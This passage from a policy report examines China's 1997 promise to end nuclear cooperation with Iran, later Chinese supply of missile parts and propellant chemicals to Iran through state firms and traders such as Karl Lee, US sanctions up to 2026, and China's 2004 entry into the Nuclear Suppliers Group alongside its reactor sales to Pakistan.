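China does not seem to have had a similar duty to report the uranium. It did not join the NPT until March 1992, and it did not agree to notify the IAEA of its nuclear exports until 1993. But it had said since 1984 that it required its customers to accept safeguards, which inspectors cannot apply to undeclared material. The Foreign Ministry's statement of November 1991 mentioned the separator and the reactor but not the uranium. A report from China at any point in the next decade would have exposed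 Iran's omission.

Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb without further processing, and 1.8 tonnes is a small amount, but Iran used it for practice:

- **Uranium metal:** in 2000 Iran converted most of one compound into metal. The IAEA could not see why, since none of Iran's existing or planned power and research reactors that it examined needed metal fuel.
- **Conversion tests:** Iran used some of another compound to test processes for the Isfahan conversion plant. Chinese uranium therefore helped Iran prepare for a plant that China had cancelled.
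- **Enrichment:** Iran first said that it had not used the hexafluoride and that 1.9 kg was missing because of leaking valves. IAEA inspectors examined the cylinders again in September 2003. In 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, an Iranian news agency acknowledged that Iran had used Chinese hexafluoride in its first enrichment work.

### The reactors that China gave up

China cancelled the larger research reactor in the autumn of 1992. American officials feared that Iran wanted it to make plutonium, partly because Iran was also trying to buy fuel-making equipment from Argentina. The US ambassador, Stapleton Roy, had raised the issue in March while touring a reactor of the same type near Beijing. A Chinese nuclear official later said that China could not supply the reactor "for technical reasons".

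The timing suggests that trade mattered more. Congress was about to vote on overriding President Bush's veto of a bill that would have put conditions on China's normal trading status. American officials said China would cancel the sale permanently if it kept that status unconditionally, but would feel free to go ahead if it did not. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not have enough votes.

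It is harder to say why China suspended the deal for the two power reactors. In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave Foreign Minister Qian Qichen an intelligence report on Iran's attempts to buy enriched uranium and nuclear components abroad. Qian answered publicly that no international law or agreement prohibited peaceful nuclear cooperation. Medeiros thinks Christopher's request was badly timed, because NPT members were about to decide whether to extend the treaty and China presented itself as a leader of the developing countries, which wanted access to nuclear technology. In September, after the treaty had been extended, Qian told Christopher that the deal was "suspended for the time being".

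By then the deal was already in trouble. China and Iran reportedly disagreed over the design, financing and site, and some American officials thought Iran could not pay. Western governments had refused to supply components, and China may not have been able to build the reactors without them. American pressure probably helped persuade China to give up a sale that it might not have been able to complete.

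### The bargain, step by step

The United States could offer to finally put into effect its nuclear cooperation agreement with China, which the two governments had signed in July 1985 (Congressional Research Service 2007). Congress had let the agreement stand but blocked exports until the president certified that China would use American nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes. The president also had to certify that China had given more information about its nonproliferation policies, showing that it was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required an additional certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

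Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's visit to Beijing in 1995 revived interest in the agreement, and the two governments negotiated from June 1996 to October 1997. Washington set four conditions. China had to stop helping Pakistan's uninspected facilities and weapons work, join a multilateral export control group, establish effective controls on nuclear and dual-use exports, and curtail even its safeguarded cooperation with Iran.

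China met the conditions in stages:

1. **27 May 1997:** the State Council told government bodies and companies that only the China National Nuclear Corporation and other designated firms could export nuclear goods. The instruction also covered technical information and exchanges of experts, which had been a particular American concern about Pakistan.
2. **10 September 1997:** China published nuclear export regulations. They set up a licensing system in which the Foreign Ministry had a formal role, introduced criminal and civil penalties, and adopted a list of goods identical to the NSG's trigger list.
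3. **16 October 1997:** China joined the Zangger Committee, its first multilateral export control group. It told the committee that it could block unlisted exports if they might contribute to proliferation, and promised dual-use regulations by July 1998.
4. **29 October 1997:** at the summit between Clinton and President Jiang Zemin in Washington, American officials announced China's promise on Iran.
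5. **12 January 1998:** Clinton signed the certifications, and the cooperation agreement came into effect in March after a period of congressional review.
6. **17 June 1998:** China issued the promised regulations on dual-use nuclear exports.

The promise on Iran was the hardest part to negotiate. Qian gave it in writing to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. China cancelled the power reactors and the conversion plant and promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. It could finish two projects that Washington considered harmless, a very small research reactor and a plant for making zirconium cladding, which encloses reactor fuel. China also agreed to stop selling Iran certain anti-ship cruise missiles.

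The NPT did not require China to stop civilian nuclear cooperation with a member whose declared facilities were under inspection. Stopping also went against China's interests in Iran, a loyal arms customer and an increasingly important source of oil. Some Chinese military and defence industry officials opposed the bans on nuclear and missile sales as empty concessions.

Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials, doubts that China gave way to obtain American reactors. By 1997 China was scaling back its nuclear power plans. It had bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia and was having difficulty fitting the different systems together. When Medeiros finished his study in 2002, Chinese companies had not bought any American reactors under the agreement.

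Jiang seems to have wanted a successful summit. It was the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader since 1985, and many in China saw it as the final step in restoring relations after Tiananmen. Deng Xiaoping had died in February, and Jiang had since sidelined rivals, so he was strong enough politically to make an unpopular concession. Clinton also needed results to show that engaging with China worked. Medeiros concludes that China made a tactical choice to improve relations with Washington and had not changed its view of nuclear cooperation with Iran.

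The American nuclear industry lobbied for the certification. *Clinton Moves to Implement Sino-U.S. Nuclear Agreement* (Diamond 1998) reports that Clinton had already announced in October that China met the legal standards. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 98–10* (1998) records the formal finding that the arrangements with China were "designed to be effective" in keeping American supplies in peaceful use. Some Republicans argued that China was still defying the NPT, but the National Security Archive notes that they could not overturn the decision.

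### Why China joined only the Zangger Committee

Joining the Zangger Committee added few obligations for China, because the NPT already required it to demand the same safeguards as the committee. Membership did commit China to a common list of controlled goods and bring its officials into regular contact with other suppliers. American officials hoped the Chinese officials would learn from the experience.

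Joining the NSG would have required much more. China had already copied the group's trigger list, but the obstacle was its requirement for full-scope safeguards, which would have barred China from agreeing to sell Pakistan any more reactors.

China had already refused to require full-scope safeguards. In January 1992 an American diplomat in Beijing argued that China should require them for the reactor it was selling to Pakistan. Wu Chengjiang, the Foreign Ministry's expert on nuclear proliferation, replied that the NPT did not require them and that China needed the sale. It therefore seems very likely that China stayed out of the NSG in 1997 to keep its Pakistani market. Washington accepted Zangger membership as meeting its condition, so the bargain ended new nuclear projects in Iran but allowed safeguarded sales to Pakistan to continue.

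### Whether the promise held

The bargain was first tested in January 1998, the month Clinton signed the certifications, when US intelligence found that the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation was negotiating with Iranian nuclear officials at Isfahan. According to Medeiros, intercepted messages showed the company's mid-level staff discussing the sale of hundreds of tons of a chemical used to make uranium hexafluoride. American officials raised the matter with Beijing in February, and China investigated and stopped the deal. Assistant Secretary of State Stanley Roth told senators that May that China had assured the United States that no transfer had taken place.

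The government kept its promise when challenged, but one of its own companies had been discussing a sale that would have undermined it. China had not yet issued its dual-use regulations, and its own officials had not found the deal. *China's Export Controls*, a 2005 Arms Control Association article, reports that China's nuclear rules by then largely matched international standards, but Beijing still relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales.

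US intelligence became less confident about the pledge after 2000. Medeiros wrote that the CIA's reports consistently confirmed China's compliance from 1997 to 2001. But the Congressional Research Service found that the CIA dropped an earlier statement that the pledge appeared to be holding from its February 2001 report, which covered the first half of 2000. This is a reason to doubt Medeiros's account of the later reports, although the omission does not mean the CIA had found a violation.

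Later statements were more worrying but still vague:

- **June 2002:** Assistant Secretary of State John Wolf expressed concern about possible Chinese-Iranian nuclear contacts "despite China's 1997 pledge".
- **February 2003:** CIA director George Tenet said that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the commitment.
- **November 2003:** an intelligence report said that "some interactions of concern" had continued in the first half of the year.
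- **May 2004:** after a new round of US sanctions on Chinese entities over Iran, Wolf said that most of the cases did not involve nuclear goods but that there were nuclear concerns too.

None of these statements named an item or said that the Chinese government had approved a sale. An Iranian opposition group was more specific in 2002, alleging that Chinese experts were working at a uranium mine at Saghand and a centrifuge facility near Isfahan. The group had correctly exposed other secret Iranian sites, which makes its claims more credible but does not prove the part about China. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation also reported a contract with China to extract uranium ore, for which the Congressional Research Service gives no date. Even if the contract was older than the promise, mining was not one of the two projects that China could finish.

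The later cases mostly involve individual companies rather than official nuclear projects. In 2007 a company in Dalian reportedly supplied Iran with specialised metals and other materials for its nuclear programme. In 2009 a Shanghai company ordered 108 Swiss-made pressure gauges, suitable for use with centrifuges, for transfer to Iran. In 2010 the IAEA was investigating an allegation that a Chinese trading company had supplied Iran with French-made valves and vacuum gauges. The company denied it, and the French manufacturer denied selling its sensitive products to China.

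By then China had voted for several rounds of UN sanctions on Iran. In September 2010 Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on nonproliferation, gave Beijing a "significant list" of Chinese companies and banks suspected of violating the sanctions. The department said China had promised to investigate. In 2014 a department official still described China's economy as the "primary source of supply" of high technology and materials for programmes in Iran and North Korea.

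Whether China kept its promise therefore depends on how broadly one reads it. China seems to have stopped major official projects. The Congressional Research Service's account of nuclear sales to Iran up to January 2015 records no new Chinese reactor or conversion plant after the pledge. But if the promise also required China to stop its traders from supplying Iran's nuclear programme, China did not keep it reliably. The government had had the legal power to block such exports since the late 1990s, so by 2010 it could no longer blame missing regulations.

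### Why this counts as the clearest success

The 1997 bargain is often called the clearest success of American efforts to restrain Chinese exports because China gave up identifiable projects. The two governments had argued over which goods China's missile pledges covered. On Iran, China named the two nuclear projects it would finish, cancelled the rest and put its promise in writing. Reactors and conversion plants are also easier to detect than shipments of small parts such as valves, because they are large and slow to build, and Chinese leaders could stop them by ordering a few state companies to end the work.

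The bargain did less to stop Iran's nuclear programme. China's withdrawal may have delayed the programme, but Iran had alternatives. Russia became a more important nuclear partner for Iran than China was, and Iran reportedly obtained its centrifuge technology from Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. In 2000, less than three years after China cancelled its conversion plant project in Iran, Iran told the IAEA about its own plant at Isfahan.

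China might also have gone back on the promise if relations with Washington worsened, since it had made the promise largely to improve them. After NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, China suspended arms control talks with the United States for about a year, but there is no sign that it revived the cancelled projects.

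## Missile supply to Iran, from state sales to private networks

In the 1980s and 1990s Chinese state companies sold Iran finished missiles. By 2026 most of the suppliers named by the US government were small trading companies in China and Hong Kong, selling parts and materials for missiles that Iran builds itself. In 1997 China agreed to stop selling Iran certain anti-ship cruise missiles, its one specific promise about missiles for Iran. It appears to have kept that promise, but it has not stopped the trade in parts and chemicals.

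The missile trade is now a larger issue than nuclear help. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Iran Fact Sheet* (2026), public reporting from the past two decades does not indicate that China has directly helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Most allegations concern dual-use technology, missile materials or sanctions evasion.

### Anti-ship missiles and the promise to stop selling them

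China began supplying Iran with Silkworm anti-ship missiles in the mid-1980s, during the Iran-Iraq War. In October 1987, after Iran had fired Silkworms at ships off Kuwait, the Reagan administration stopped easing its controls on high-technology exports to China. Chinese officials still denied supplying the missiles but said China would act to keep them from reaching Iran, and Washington resumed easing the controls in March 1988. Four years later, in a similar deal over the M-11 missile, Washington again gave China relief from a penalty in return for an assurance. The Congressional Research Service described China's assurances in the 1980s as "vague and unsatisfactory".

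The anti-ship missile sales broke no international agreement. The MTCR covers cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones, but its strictest controls begin at a range of 300 km, much farther than these missiles fly. The C-802, which China sold Iran in the 1990s, has a range of about 60 miles (100 km). It resembles the French Exocet, so a rule against such missiles would have restricted Western exporters too. China's 1994 pledge to the United States did not apply either, because it covered only ground-to-ground missiles.

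The C-802 still seriously worried the US Navy. In early 1996 Vice Admiral John Scott Redd, commander of the US Fifth Fleet, disclosed that Iran had test-fired one in the Arabian Sea. In July he said that Iran also had Chinese patrol boats able to carry the missile and was modifying other boats to carry it. Iran could use these weapons to threaten warships and the tankers that carry the Gulf's oil.

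American law did cover this sale, but the Clinton administration reportedly decided not to apply the Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Act on the grounds that the number and type of missiles were not "destabilizing". The administration had as much discretion in interpreting that word as it had with "willfully" in the ring magnet case.

In the bargain of October 1997, China promised Washington that it would stop these sales and new nuclear projects. In January 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen said that President Jiang Zemin had confirmed the assurance to him in Beijing. The public learned the details mainly from Cohen, as it had learned the details of China's 1988 promise about the Middle East mainly from Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci.

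China seems to have kept the promise for finished missiles. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that, according to official US reports, the Chinese government has stopped transferring complete missile systems. But Iran may no longer have needed to buy them. In July 1996 *Jane's Defence Weekly* suggested that Chinese and Iranian engineers were producing a modified C-802 together. A ban on sales would not necessarily have ended that work, just as the 1994 ban on selling missiles to Pakistan did not stop China from helping to build a missile factory there.

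### Ballistic missiles and guidance parts

Robert Gates, then CIA director, told senators in January 1992 that Iran's main sources of special weapons since its war with Iraq had been North Korea, for long-range Scud missiles, and China. He said China had supplied "battlefield missiles, cruise missiles, and nuclear-related technologies". The battlefield missiles included the CSS-8, a Chinese anti-aircraft missile converted to hit targets on the ground. China reportedly supplied several dozen. The missile's range was 150 km, half the MTCR threshold, so this sale also fell outside the regime's strictest controls.

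Iran wanted to make longer-range missiles itself. It had reportedly bought Scuds from Libya, Syria and North Korea, and had Chinese and North Korean technical help to build and improve them. Several press reports from these years described Chinese help that would have been harder to reconcile with China's pledges:

- **March 1992:** China was reportedly negotiating to sell Iran gyroscopes for missile guidance, a month after its first public pledge on the MTCR guidelines.
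- **1993:** Israeli intelligence sources said that Iran was developing a solid-fuel missile based on the Chinese M-9, under a deal that included Chinese technology.
- **Mid-1994 to mid-1995:** the CIA reportedly found that China had delivered dozens or perhaps hundreds of missile guidance systems, along with computerised machine tools.

The evidence for these reports is uneven. The first describes only a negotiation, and Israel had an obvious interest in drawing attention to Iran's missiles. The CIA finding is the most important, but it became public through a newspaper, and it is unclear whether the deliveries came before or after China's joint statement with the United States of 4 October 1994. If they came after, they went against the MTCR guidelines that China had just reaffirmed, but not its new export ban, which covered only complete missiles.

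As of September 1996, the US government had not determined that any Chinese missile-related sale to Iran broke the rules. Two years later, the Rumsfeld Commission reported that China had "carried out extensive transfers" to Iran's solid-fuel missile programme. The Clinton administration first found a violation involving Iran in November 2000, as part of its deal over the M-11, and immediately waived the penalties.

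China moved from supplying missiles to supplying parts and know-how. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 1996 that China pursued technology transfers partly because they did not necessarily violate international treaties. Such transfers could also enable a buyer to make missiles for sale to others.

### Sanctions on the state companies

The United States imposed penalties much more readily after Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act in 2000. The law requires the president to report to Congress any foreign person when there is "credible information" that the person transferred to Iran goods on the control regimes' lists. The president may then impose sanctions. It let an administration act sooner, and on less evidence, than the State Department did in the M-11 case. Congress later extended the law to Syria and North Korea.

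The George W. Bush administration relied on sanctions more than its predecessor did and aimed some of them at what the Congressional Research Service calls "serial proliferators". One of its main targets was China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO), a large state-owned arms conglomerate. In May 2003 the United States banned imports from NORINCO for two years over missile-related help to Iran.

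In June 2006 the US Treasury sanctioned China Precision Machinery, the exporter of the M-11 and the C-802. According to Lincy (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the reason was a sale of MTCR-controlled goods to the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, the Iranian organisation responsible for solid-fuel missiles. The Treasury also listed China Great Wall, the satellite launch company that Washington had sanctioned over Pakistan in the 1990s. It removed China Great Wall from the list in 2008, after the company adopted a programme to prevent further such dealings.

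The deal with China Great Wall suggests that sanctions can work on a company with foreign business to lose. The company sold satellite launches to foreign customers, so it had a reason to police itself. Lincy, who directs the Wisconsin Project, thinks Chinese state companies' export practices have generally improved as China has tightened its rules.

State companies still made some sales to Iran, however. In 2017 the Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang, an exporter that belongs to one of China's two big state aerospace groups. The company had sold more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and specialised sensors to an Iranian maker of military electronics. The State Department sanctioned it again in February 2020 for supporting Iran's missile programme. Lincy concludes that state companies still help supply Iran, but less openly than before.

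### Karl Lee

The best-known private supplier is Li Fangwei, a businessman in Dalian also known as Karl Lee. From the late 2000s, according to Lincy, he sold directly to the developers of Iran's ballistic missiles. His goods included gyroscopes and accelerometers, which help guide a missile, as well as high-strength alloys and graphite. In 2019 the State Department concluded that his supplies had helped Iran improve the accuracy, range and lethality of its missiles.

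The State Department sanctioned Lee 12 times between 2010 and 2019. Prosecutors in New York indicted him twice, the second time in 2014, over payments that had passed through American banks. That year the State Department also offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. These measures do not seem to have put him out of business. A 2018 study by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, suggested that he was still trading from Dalian with the help of relatives.

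China's Foreign Ministry responded to the 2014 indictment by objecting to the United States' use of its domestic law to sanction Chinese companies and individuals. Lincy found no sign that the government had pressed Lee to stop. The House Armed Services Committee went further that year and asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to report on China's "support" for his sales. There is good public evidence that China tolerated Lee, but much weaker evidence that it actively helped him.

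Two other cases show how much enforcement depended on China. Between 2005 and 2012, Sihai Cheng supplied thousands of items to an Iranian company involved in uranium enrichment. Police arrested him in London in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years. Zongcheng Yi, whom American prosecutors accused of buying similar goods for Iran, apparently stayed in China. In August 2020 the prosecutors asked to drop the case, presumably because they had little hope of arresting him. China took no action against Cheng or his partners, and its officials reportedly complained about American enforcement against Chinese citizens.

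China has sometimes cooperated. Around 2011 it helped with the seizure in South Korea of a banned metal that Iran had tried to buy from a Chinese company. But such cases seem to be exceptions. In 2022 the United States raised missile-related cases with Beijing, and most were still unresolved when the State Department published its compliance report the next year. The 2024 and 2025 editions do not discuss the subject, but another State Department report found that Chinese firms and individuals were still working to supply weapons programmes, including Iran's, in 2023 and 2024.

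### Which goods Chinese law controlled

Whether China failed to enforce its own law depends on what a company sold and when. China published its missile export regulations in August 2002, with a control list modelled on the MTCR's. Under a catch-all control in the regulations, exporters must also seek a licence for an unlisted item if they know or should know that it is meant for a weapons programme.

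| Goods for Iran | Supplier | Position under the control lists |
|---|---|---|
| Silkworm, C-802 and CSS-8 missiles, 1980s and 1990s | State sales | Below the MTCR's 300 km threshold |
| Guidance systems, 1994 to 1995 | Unnamed | Probably MTCR Category II; China had no published list |
| Goods behind the 2006 sanctions on China Precision Machinery | State company | On the MTCR list; on China's too, if sold after August 2002 and the lists matched |
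| Gyroscopes, accelerometers, alloys and graphite, from the late 2000s | Karl Lee | Depends on grade and performance; catch-all applies |
| Chamber for testing missile parts, 2009 | Chinese subsidiary of a German company | Not on the MTCR list; catch-all could apply |
| Sodium perchlorate, 2025 and 2026 | Traders | An ingredient for making missile fuel, not the fuel itself; catch-all could apply |

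Some of the trade clearly involved listed goods. The State Department reported that in 2018 Chinese entities supplied "MTCR-controlled items" to missile programmes in Iran and three other countries. China said in 2003 that its export control lists were almost the same as the MTCR's, so it very probably had the legal power to block most of those exports.

Many other goods fall just below the thresholds on the lists but still work in a missile. To stop these, customs officers need to know who the customer is. This is hard for any government with as much trade as China has, but it does not explain the Lee case. His customer was the Shahid Bagheri group, a missile maker that the UN Security Council had named in an annex to its first sanctions resolution on Iran, which China voted for in December 2006. Because of who the buyer was, the catch-all control applied even if none of the goods Lee sold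 were on a list.

### Propellant chemicals

Solid-fuel missiles need large amounts of propellant, and China has become an important source of the ingredients. An early case came to light in July 2007. American officials reportedly said that a Chinese entity had tried earlier that year to ship a large quantity of propellant chemicals to the Shahid Bagheri group, and that Singapore had intercepted the container with help from American intelligence. The United States told China that the shipment violated UN resolutions, which required every state to prevent exports that could help Iran develop a means of delivering nuclear weapons.

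The trade drew much more attention in 2025. On 29 April the Treasury sanctioned five China-based entities over a network that bought propellant ingredients for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that controls much of Iran's missile arsenal. Two weeks later it sanctioned six more entities and four Chinese citizens for helping Iran learn to make critical missile materials itself.

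In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war that destroyed part of Iran's missile industry and left the country urgently needing new supplies. In late October CNN reported further shipments from China to Iran of sodium perchlorate, a chemical used to make solid missile fuel. On 12 November the U.S. Treasury sanctioned 32 people and companies in eight jurisdictions, including China and Hong Kong (*Treasury Disrupts Iran’s Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*, 2025). Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, reported that one of the networks was a three-man partnership accused of buying sodium perchlorate and another propellant chemical in China for Iran's state arms industry. The three men were based in Iran, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so some of the organisers were outside China's jurisdiction, although China could still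 control exports of the chemicals.

The shipments apparently continued during the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran Watch (2026), a website run by the Wisconsin Project, summarised a *Telegraph* report of 3 April that four Iranian ships had docked in Iran since the fighting started and a fifth ship was nearing Iranian waters. Observers believed that all five were carrying sodium perchlorate. The ships had sailed from Gaolan, a port in southern China with some of the country's largest chemical storage terminals. Nobody outside the trade seems to have inspected the cargoes, so the report of what they contained is an informed inference.

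If the report is right, China would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the shipments. Unlike Lee's gyroscopes, which could be sent in small parcels, bulk chemicals have to go by ship. These ships belonged to Iran's state shipping line, were already under US sanctions, and loaded at a single port. Chinese officials could have asked what was on board and who had ordered it. But sodium perchlorate also has civilian uses, and China's missile list may not include it. China may therefore be able to argue that its exporters broke no specific rule, although the catch-all control would apply to any exporter who knew or should have known where the chemical was going.

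### China's position on the sanctions

China distinguishes between UN Security Council sanctions and those that the United States imposes alone. It voted for four rounds of UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, after bargaining to weaken them. In 2007, it joined Russia in opposing a ban on Iran's arms imports. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton later said that China "went along" with the 2010 round only after "much diplomatic effort and arm twisting". China rejected the additional American and European measures as an expansion of what the Council had agreed. When the State Department said in October 2010 that China had promised to investigate certain companies, the Foreign Ministry replied, without mentioning any investigations, that China was following "the letter" of the UN resolutions.

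This position has some legal force, because UN members must carry out binding Security Council decisions, while no rule obliges China to enforce American law against its own citizens. But it is a weak defence in most of the missile cases before 2015, because UN resolutions required states to prevent exports that could help Iran's missile programme.

Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran in late September 2025. The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six world powers in 2015 had lifted most UN sanctions but allowed participants to restore them if Iran broke its commitments. The restored sanctions cover Iran's nuclear, missile and arms programmes, and the US Treasury reminded all UN members that they must enforce them, as Iran International reported. China and Russia maintain that the three European governments had no right to restore the sanctions and that the restrictions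 lapsed in October 2025 along with the resolution that endorsed the deal.

The United States and China therefore no longer agree on which rules apply. The United States considers any Chinese shipment that helps Iran's missile programme a violation of international law, while China considers the UN restrictions to have ended and its exporters to be bound only by Chinese law. That makes the gaps in China's control list more important than in 2010, when China accepted that the UN rules were binding.

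### Sanctions during the war of 2026

In April 2026 the State Department wrote that "entities in China" were Iran's primary source for "a range of equipment, goods, and technology" used in its ballistic missile programme. A department official had said much the same in 2014. Washington has named many Chinese companies in connection with Iran's missiles, which is consistent with the 2026 statement. But the United States made that statement during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, when it had more reason than usual to put pressure on Iran's suppliers.

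The sanctions that followed covered more than missile parts. On 8 May the U.S. Treasury said in *Economic Fury Disrupts Networks Supplying Weapons and UAV Components to Iran* that a company in Ningbo had supplied or tried to supply millions of dollars' worth of carbon fibre and other aerospace materials, ultimately for a Revolutionary Guard organisation that works on missiles and drones. The same day, the State Department sanctioned several China-based entities for providing satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, in a statement republished as Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026). If that is accurate, Chinese companies were helping Iran aim its weapons as well as build them. A missile control list does not obviously cover commercial satellite images.

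These measures came days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in China. An analyst told The Jerusalem Post that the measures were still narrow and gave Iran time to find other suppliers.

### The alleged sale of shoulder-fired missiles

The most serious accusation of 2026 came in the Treasury's May announcement, which said that an Iranian government agency "has sought to purchase" finished weapons from China, including shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The Treasury accused a Shanghai trading company of helping the agency, and companies in Hong Kong and Belarus of acting as intermediaries. On 10 June the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and entities that "have sought to source and purchase" such weapons for the Revolutionary Guard, according to Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran's Weapons Procurement* (2026).

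Both American government statements describe attempts to buy shoulder-fired missiles, but neither alleges that China agreed to sell them or that any arrived in Iran. Some news coverage went further, including The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on networks buying anti-aircraft missiles for Iran*.

Shoulder-fired missiles are far too small to fall under the MTCR, so a sale would not break any of China's missile pledges. But it would differ from the trade in parts, because a private trader can buy carbon fibre or a gyroscope on the open market, whereas modern anti-aircraft missiles come from state arms manufacturers. A confirmed delivery from China would therefore suggest that the government had either approved it or lost control of its own weapons. It would also breach the restored UN arms embargo, if that embargo is valid.

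### Iran's buyers in Beijing

The United States widened its campaign in August 2026, when the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* announced sanctions on nearly 60 people, companies and ships. They included a network of more than 20, many in China and Hong Kong, that the Treasury accused of buying equipment for Iranian missile development and nuclear research. One person in China had allegedly arranged the purchase of an accelerometer, the same kind of item Lee had sold. The Treasury also said it would give every country a deadline to shut down the Iranian activity it had identified, and would act itself if a government did not.

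On 29 September the United States sanctioned 13 more people and entities, some of them in China and Hong Kong. One was a representative of Iran's defence ministry in Beijing, whom the Treasury accused of coordinating purchases of finished weapons as well as dual-use components (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

He was not the first Iranian official to face this accusation. In 2023 the State Department sanctioned Iran's defence attaché in Beijing for coordinating military purchases from China, according to USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Missile & Military Supply Network*. In June 2026 the Treasury named another Iranian in China as facilitating the defence ministry's purchases there, according to its *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs*.

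These cases weaken the argument that China has too many small exporters to watch. Foreign defence attachés can work in Beijing only with the Chinese government's consent. If the American accusations are correct, China could have restricted some of Iran's main buyers without inspecting shipments, by telling Iran to stop or by expelling the officials involved.

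## Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group while building reactors in Pakistan

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2004, it accepted the group's requirement for full-scope safeguards, which rules out reactor sales to Pakistan. The group exempted two reactors that China had already contracted to build there, but China has since agreed to build five more. China says agreements it made before joining cover these sales, while the United States says the exemption covered only the original two reactors.

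A state corporation, China National Nuclear Corporation, builds Pakistan's reactors openly over several years, often with Chinese loans. Beijing therefore cannot claim that it is unable to control the exporter, whereas its control over the exporters of missile parts to Iran was often unclear. The dispute over the reactors is about what China promised and whether anyone could hold it to that.

### The application of January 2004

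Assistant Secretary of State John Wolf wrote that China joined only the Zangger Committee in 1997 for the "obvious" reason that it was supplying a reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province. His statement appears in the House Committee on International Relations' hearing record, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

By 2002 Chinese officials were asking how the NSG treated contracts that a new member had already signed. They asked again in Vienna in the autumn of 2003, which Wolf took as "a sure sign of serious intent". China applied to join the NSG on 26 January 2004. It began talks on joining the Missile Technology Control Regime two weeks later, as Kerr and Boese reported in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*.

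On the day it applied, China also wrote to the IAEA that, once admitted, it would "act in accordance with the NSG Guidelines" and control its exports of nuclear and dual-use items. In practice the main new obligation was full-scope safeguards. According to Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, China already required its customers to use its nuclear exports peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards and ask permission before passing anything on, but the safeguards had to cover only what it sold. Now it said it would write full-scope safeguards into its law, or impose them by State Council decree if the legislation took too long.

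The State Department had first suggested membership in 1995, and it supported the application. Wolf said that the department wanted China to follow the same rules as other suppliers and Chinese officials to hear regularly from 40 other governments. It also expected China to support President Bush's proposed ban on further transfers of technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. When asked what China would gain, Wolf said it would have a place in the group that sets the rules for nuclear trade. Beijing had complained for years that other exporters wrote the rules without it.

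### The hearing of 18 May

China signed the contract for a second reactor at Chashma on 5 May 2004, 13 days before the hearing. Representative Nick Smith said that China was flouting the Nuclear Suppliers Group's principles just before joining it, and pointed out that the group had no means of enforcement. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that Beijing had enough control over its own companies. He also warned that China might later justify more reactors as "follow on contracts", and he wanted the exact scope of the Pakistani deal in writing before the group admitted China.

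Wolf replied that the United States would prefer that nobody sell Pakistan reactors, but that Chashma-2 would be under IAEA safeguards and the NSG had always let new members complete deals made before they joined. China had offered to give the group the details, though the guidelines did not require this. Wolf also expected China to be an easier member than Russia, which had caused difficulties in the NSG, probably in part to protect its nuclear sales to India. He said that protecting such a relationship was "not an issue for China".

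Representative Gary Ackerman asked whether Wolf had seen the contract. Wolf said he had not and was not aware that anyone had asked for it. The department had asked China for "full information" on any project China wanted to exempt, but as far as Wolf knew, China had not answered. "Maybe we did not think about asking for the contract," he said. Ackerman suggested that the reactor might not qualify for the exemption.

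Ten days later, on 28 May, the NSG admitted China at its annual meeting. Nothing suggests that China broke a rule by signing when it did, since the exemption required only that the contract predate China's membership. But Chinese officials had been asking about the exemption for two years, so they very probably timed the contract to fit it.

### What China told the group

The public knows what China said about Pakistan in 2004 only from other people's accounts. The most detailed is in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (2011), by Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. He cited people present when China joined, who said it told the other members that it had no intention of selling Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. China also reportedly listed the goods it still had to deliver under its old agreement with Pakistan. The Hindu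 reported that other members pointed to a Chinese declaration limiting the exemption to equipment and fuel for those two reactors.

Thomas Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, gave senators a looser account in May 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said that members had agreed to exempt plants "which China had initiated" but not to an "open-ended clause". The word "initiated" might cover a reactor that the two countries had started to plan. If China spoke only of its intentions, as it did in its missile pledge of 2000, it could later say that they had changed. Even so, an itemised list would be hard to explain if China thought the exemption had no limit.

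China's behaviour over the next few years also fits the narrow version. Sharad Joshi of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies cites a leaked American cable from 2006 in which a Chinese Foreign Ministry official called reports of a deal for two more reactors baseless and said that China would meet its obligations as an NSG member.

### The claim about 2003

China and Pakistan nevertheless agreed on two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, in October 2008. The Chinese government did not announce the project to the NSG. In March 2010 Hibbs found it on a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing, where a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation had listed its construction work. Until then he had heard only rumours and unconfirmed statements from Pakistani officials.

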